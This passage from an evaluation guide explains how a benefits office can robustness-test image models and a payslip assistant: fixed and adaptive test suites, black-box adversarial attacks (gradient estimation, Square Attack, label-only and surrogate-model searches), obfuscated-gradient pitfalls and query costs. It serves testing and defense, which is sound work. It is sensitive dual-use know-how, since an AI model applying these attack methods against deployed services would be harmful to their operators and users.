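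The upper confidence bound rule uses earlier results to choose which type to test, which tends to make the measured failure rates slightly too low. If a type's first batch happens to show too many failures, the office tests it again and corrects the figure. The office runs fewer tests on a type that happens to show too few, so its rate can stay too low.

### Why adaptive scores are hard to compare

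Adaptive testing searches only the variations that the tester includes. Testing a screw detector with colored spots can't show how motion blur affects it, and the runway search varied neither the weather nor the airport. If nobody at the delivery robot's firm has thought of salt, it won't be among the listed types, so adaptive testing can't select it.

Running a separate search for each model also gives each model a different test. Isaku and colleagues ran all three detectors on the spots found for each detector, using 25 new pictures. The table gives the percentage of spots that caused a failure.

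| Detector tested | Spots found for "Black screws" | Spots found for "Screws and other objects" | Spots found for "More varied settings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws | 42.9 | 29.8 | 18.4 |
| Screws and other objects | 16.6 | 37.3 | 8.3 |
| More varied settings | 0.8 | 2.4 | 15.2 |

The "Black screws" detector fails much more often than the "Screws and other objects" detector on the spots found for "Black screws", but less often on the spots found for "Screws and other objects". It is fairer to run every detector on the spots from all the searches. With equal weight for the three sets of spots, the detectors fail about 30%, 21% and 6% of the time. But adding a fourth detector would add new spots and change all the scores.

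### A fixed core with an adaptive part

The office can get comparable scores and still look for new failures if it divides its tests between a fixed core and a search for new failures. Suppose it can run 1,500 tests. A core of 12 perturbation types at three severities, with 30 payslips for each setting, uses 1,080 of them. The office runs the same core on every assistant and every new version, and compares them using only these results. With 90 payslips per type, a failure rate of 20% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

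The other 420 tests can be adaptive. The core results provide the starting scores, so the office doesn't need a blind first round. It could use 200 tests to choose among perturbation types, with potential harm to claimants as the impact score, and 220 to try settings between the three severities and combinations such as dim light with tilt. Choosing a tenth of the adaptive tests at random would keep the search from focusing on one kind of failure.

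Clerks should look at every picture that causes a failure, because a search for failures can easily end up selecting payslips that nobody can read. The office should also repeat each failed test with new payslips, as it would for the worst result in the core.

If the developers will see the results, the adaptive part has to leave out the secret perturbation types. Confirmed failures can go into the next version of the core. The office should then also run the older assistants on the new core, or report the old and new types separately, so that readers don't mistake a harder test for a worse assistant.

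## How to test a model without access to its gradients

Most of the tests described so far need only a model's answers. The benefits office can blur a payslip, send it to the assistant and check the result, even if another company owns the assistant. Finding a worst-case perturbation is harder because the tester has to choose a change for every pixel, whereas the runway search had only two settings.

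With the model's weights, a tester would normally use *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the model's loss $L$, then repeats this from the new picture:

$$x_{t+1}=\operatorname{clip}\big(x_t+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and "clip" pulls each value back within the allowed distance of the original.

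If the office rents its assistant and reaches it only through an interface, it can't compute this gradient. Even if the office has the weights, the assistant may contain steps without a useful gradient. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and looking up an employer in a register has no slope at all. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) runs such a step normally when the model produces its answer and replaces it with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For a noise filter whose output is close to its input, it treats the slope as 1. The method requires the weights of the rest of the model, so a tester with only an interface needs other methods.

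### Estimating the gradient from pairs of queries

Suppose the interface returns a score for every possible answer. Let $f(x)$ be the score of the right answer minus the highest other score, so that $f$ turns negative when the model makes a mistake. To estimate how $f$ depends on pixel value $i$, the tester can raise and lower that value by a small amount $h$ and compare:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

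where $e_i$ is 1 for value $i$ and 0 elsewhere. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and a search may need hundreds of gradients. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, reduce this cost by updating only 128 values at a time. They also search for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge it to fit the picture, which leaves 3,072 values to choose.

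Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the pixels at once, in random directions $u_1,\dots,u_n$:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

Each pair of queries measures the slope along one direction, and the formula multiplies each direction by its slope and averages the results. For example, if a picture has two pixels and the true gradient is $(2,-1)$, the slope is 1 along $(1,1)$ and 3 along $(1,-1)$. The estimate is then $\tfrac12[(1,1)+3(1,-1)]=(2,-1)$, which equals the true gradient.

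The gradient estimate is very rough when it uses far fewer directions than the picture has pixels. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, two for each of 25 directions, on pictures with 268,203 values. If $f$ is roughly linear near the picture, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about $\sqrt{25/268{,}203}\approx0.01$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The estimate still works over many steps because small changes to many pixels add up.

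The method was tested on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 5% of the brightness range. To succeed, it had to make the model give one particular wrong answer, chosen at random, which is harder than causing just any wrong answer.

| What the interface returns | Success rate (%) | Median queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2 | 11,550 |
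| The top answer and its score | 93.6 | 49,624 |
| The top answer only | 90 | 2.7 million |

In the last row, the tester has no score to compare. Ilyas and colleagues made a substitute score by adding slight random noise to 50 copies of the picture and counting how many still got the desired answer. This is why this search needed about 54 times as many queries as the one with a single score.

Estimated gradients also work for quantities that have no true gradient. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) looked for small changes to a picture that make a vision-language model write a longer description, which takes more time and energy. Across four models and two sets of pictures, the descriptions became 47 to 128% longer on average. Two methods that normally need the tested model's gradients changed the length by only −9 to +18% when the researchers ran them without that access. But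 *VLMInferSlow* needs an interface that returns probabilities for the model's possible next words, which many testers won't have.

### Random search

A tester can also skip the gradient and try random changes. *Square Attack*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, works like this when each pixel value has its own limit:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts the colors up or down by the full amount allowed.
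2. Pick a square at a random position and choose at random, for each of the three color channels, whether to shift it fully up or fully down.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if $f$ falls, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the model makes a mistake or the queries run out.

Squares work well because many image classifiers use filters that process small square patches. On ResNet-50, attacks using squares took 73 queries on average, compared with 339 for attacks that changed the same number of scattered pixels.

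The table shows results for four ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with the same 5% limit and at most 10,000 queries per picture. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. The last row comes from *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026).

| Model | Success rate (%) | Average queries | Median queries |
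|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100 | 31 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 73 | 11 |
| Inception-v3 | 99.7 | 197 | 24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.9 | 204 | 102 |

A median of 1 means that the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half the pictures. They seem to work less well on ViT-B/16, a transformer, which processes pictures differently from the other three. Krone and colleagues' own method trains a small network during the search to predict which perturbations will do harm. On ViT-B/16 it had a lower median (79 queries) but a higher average (311).

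These success rates are so high because the models weren't trained against worst-case perturbations. Krone and colleagues also tested a model that was, using 100 small pictures from CIFAR-10. Their search fooled it on 18 of them, the same number as PGD with full access to the gradients. With so few pictures, the true rates could differ by several percentage points, but the test was clearly still useful without the gradients.

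### Searching with final answers only

Many interfaces return only an answer. The tester then learns nothing from a query unless the answer changes, so the search starts from a perturbation large enough to cause a mistake and tries to shrink it. For a direction $v$, the distance to the nearest mistake is

$$g(v)=\min\{r>0:\ \text{the model is wrong on } x+rv\}.$$

The tester can measure this distance by repeatedly halving an interval, and ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its starting length. A common type of search uses directions that move each pixel value either up or down by the same amount. It reverses the direction for half the picture, keeps the change if $g$ falls, and then does the same for quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

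The starting direction matters a lot when queries are scarce. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, choose it from the mix of coarse and fine patterns in the picture. On ResNet-50, the median distance to a mistake in that direction was 6.9% of the brightness range, compared with 34% for Gaussian noise. With at most 50 queries per picture, their full method's success rate was 32.5 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's. Label-only testing therefore now takes far fewer queries than the 2.7 million used in 2018, although that earlier search had the harder task of producing a particular wrong answer.

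The search can stall when a block contains pixels that should move in opposite directions, because the effects cancel and reversing the whole block doesn't help. Some queries may take more work than others, for example if a clerk has to look at every payslip the assistant rejects. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) adapts label-only searches to these differences and reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

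### Using perturbations from a similar model

The method that needs the fewest queries is to download an open model that does the same task, use its gradients to find perturbations, and send the perturbed pictures to the model under test. This can take as little as one query per picture and doesn't require the tested model's scores. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 open models to attack Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels pictures. It changed the top label on 91 of 100 pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries each.

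That figure probably overstates the number of real mistakes, because the study counted any change of the top label as a success, and the service can return "dog" and "dog like mammal" for the same picture. Producing a particular wrong answer is much harder. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier test on another commercial service, Clarifai, in which only 18% of the perturbations designed to do this carried over.

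Liu and colleagues warn that methods based on a substitute model work much worse when the substitute and the tested model have different architectures or deal with different kinds of pictures. If the perturbations do no harm, the tester can't tell whether the model is robust or the substitute was a poor match. Trying the same perturbed pictures on a few other open models helps a little, because if those models withstand them too, the perturbations were probably weak.

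### Why a failed search is weak evidence

A successful search proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed one may only mean that the search was bad. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues took a model trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ran several searches for $\ell_2$ changes of the same size.

| Search | Uses gradients? | Accuracy left (%) |
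|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | No | 94.9 |
| SimBA | No | 75.8 |
| PGD, one start | Yes | 69.2 |
| PGD, 100 starts | Yes | 36.0 |
| Bandits | No | 32.4 |
| Square Attack | No | 2.4 |

A tester who ran only SignHunter would have reported that the model was very robust, but the model's worst-case accuracy is at most 2.4%. Even PGD, which uses the gradients, missed most of the failures with one start and about a third with 100 starts.

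Some models are designed in ways that make gradient searches misleading. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted, and found that seven relied on what they call *obfuscated gradients*. Some contained steps that can't be differentiated, some added randomness, and some ran so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. Athalye and colleagues adapted their searches to these obstacles, then fully defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. Models protected by any of those six defenses alone were only 0 to 9% accurate under the adapted searches.

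Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a search is failing for this reason:

- a single large step does better than many small ones
- a search without gradients does better than one with them
- random sampling finds failures that the gradient search misses
- a larger limit on the perturbation doesn't lead to more failures
- some pictures survive even with no limit at all

A tester who has access only to the model's interface can still check the last two signs and compare random sampling with the chosen search. But a model that shows none of the five signs may still have weaknesses that the test missed. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that the list doesn't cover every case, although researchers had begun to treat it as a sufficient test.

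*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that can mislead testers who rely on scores. The defense leaves the model unchanged but alters the probabilities it returns, steering an attack's search in unhelpful directions without ever changing the top answer. On CIFAR-10, this cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% with at most 1,000 queries per picture.

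The defense never changes the top answer, so the same perturbed pictures fool the model with and without it. A tester who relied on Square Attack would conclude that 69% of the pictures were safe, even though a harmful perturbation exists for at least 99% of the full set. Another defense in the comparison, which multiplies the model's raw scores by a random number, also leaves the top answer unchanged and cut the attack's success rate to 47.3%.

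In their main experiments, Javeri and colleagues tested only searches that use scores. A search that uses only labels would receive the same answers with or without the defense, so it should do equally well. The defense may still be worthwhile against an attacker who needs scores and can make only a few queries. It does not protect against fog or road salt, which harm a picture without any search. It also makes the probabilities less useful to honest users, since on ImageNet it moved an average of 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others.

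The office should therefore run at least one search that uses scores and one that doesn't. If neither succeeds, it can report that it found no failure within a given limit and number of queries, and name the methods.

### What random sampling can support

Random sampling is worse at finding rare failures, but it can support a statement about how common they are. If the model fails on a share $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when

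$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ draws with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 300 draws, the limit is 1%. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 draws without a failure. If one draw fails, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$.

The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled from. Suppose the office tests 100 payslips with each of 12 perturbation types and sees no failures. The limit is $3/1{,}200=0.25\%$ for an even mixture of the types, but $3/100=3\%$ for any single type. If half the payslips in use had stains, the assistant could fail on up to 1.5% of all payslips because of stains alone. The calculation gives no limit for types outside the 12.

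The draws also have to be independent. Testing 300 random blurs of one payslip gives a limit only for that payslip. The formula doesn't apply to an adaptive search either, because each try depends on the results of the last.

Testing with random noise reveals little about the worst case. Suppose the border between right and wrong answers is flat near a picture with 150,528 pixel values, and the shortest change that causes a wrong answer has length 1. Random noise of length 100 would cross the border only about once in 19,000 draws, because almost none of the noise is directed toward the border. A tester who tried 10,000 draws would probably see no failure, even though a change a hundredth as long can cause one.

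### Practical limits of commercial interfaces

A model can be attacked even when it returns incomplete scores. When Ilyas and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, it returned a list of labels whose length varied from picture to picture, the confidence scores didn't add up to one, and there was no public list of all the labels. They still made the service label a picture of skiers as a dog, by starting from a picture of a dog and gradually blending in the skiers. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this picture took about 20,000 queries.

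If a model's outputs are random, even small random errors in its scores can cause large errors in the estimated slope. With the step of $h=0.0001$ that Chen and colleagues used in *ZOO*, a random error of 0.001 in each score produces an error of about 7 in the slope. Averaging 100 repeats reduces this to 0.7 but requires 100 times as many queries. A larger step also reduces the error, but the estimate then describes a wider region around the picture.

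Hidden preprocessing can erase small changes to a picture before they reach the model. An ordinary picture file stores 256 brightness levels, so its smallest change is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the interface accepts only such files, rounding removes a step of 0.0001, so both queries send the same picture and the estimated gradient is zero. A service may also shrink a picture from 1,120 to 224 pixels a side, which merges every 25 pixels into one and removes most fine patterns. The result is still a fair test of the whole service, but it might not hold for the same model in a different product.

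If the company updates the model without notice halfway through a test, some results will come from the old model and some from the new one. The office could check for this by sending the same 300 control payslips before, during and after the test. If an update changes the answer on 1% of payslips, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 answers will change. If the model's outputs are random, the office would first have to measure how often the answers change without an update. It should also record the date and any version number with every result.

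Ilyas and colleagues mention a service that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. Prices have changed since, but the table shows how much the methods differ in cost.

| Method | Queries | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations from 20 open models, per picture | 2.9 | Less than 1 cent |
| Square Attack on ViT-B/16, per picture | 204 | $0.49 |
| Random-direction gradients with all scores, per picture | 11,550 | $28 |
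| One gradient by changing single pixel values | 301,056 | $723 |
| Random-direction gradients with labels only, per picture | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

The third and last rows are for finding a particular wrong answer, so they overstate what the office would need to find any mistake at all.

### Deeper access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can ask the developer for more than customers get. The options below run from least to most access.

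| Access | What the evaluator can add | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Tests of the service as customers use it | Updates, altered scores and hidden preprocessing |
| Fixed version with full, unaltered scores | Repeatable tests and cheaper searches | A search may miss failures that gradients would reveal |
| Gradients on request, without the weights | PGD | The gradients may be misleading |
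| Weights on the developer's computers | Smooth replacements for awkward steps, study of internal features, worst-case proofs | The developer may limit time or software |
| A copy of the weights | Retraining and unlimited tests | The copy may differ from the model in use |

The third option is unusual for commercial services but familiar in mathematics. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, explain that optimization theorists use "black box" both for a source that returns only a function's value and for one that also returns its gradient. An evaluator who has agreed to "black-box access" should therefore check what the developer means by it.

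An evaluator can check supplied gradients with a few queries. If the gradient implies a slope of 3 along some direction, but two queries along that direction give a slope near zero, the gradient or the scores are unreliable.

For noise that isn't in the test, the main benefit of having the weights may be access to the model's internal features. The evaluator could use these, as Mintun and colleagues did, to measure how close a new disturbance, such as salt on a lens, is to the types in the test. It could also retrain its copy of the model on one perturbation type and see which others improve. If the developer will grant only one request, the best choice for the office seems to be a fixed version with unaltered scores and a description of the preprocessing, because that would improve every test in its suite.
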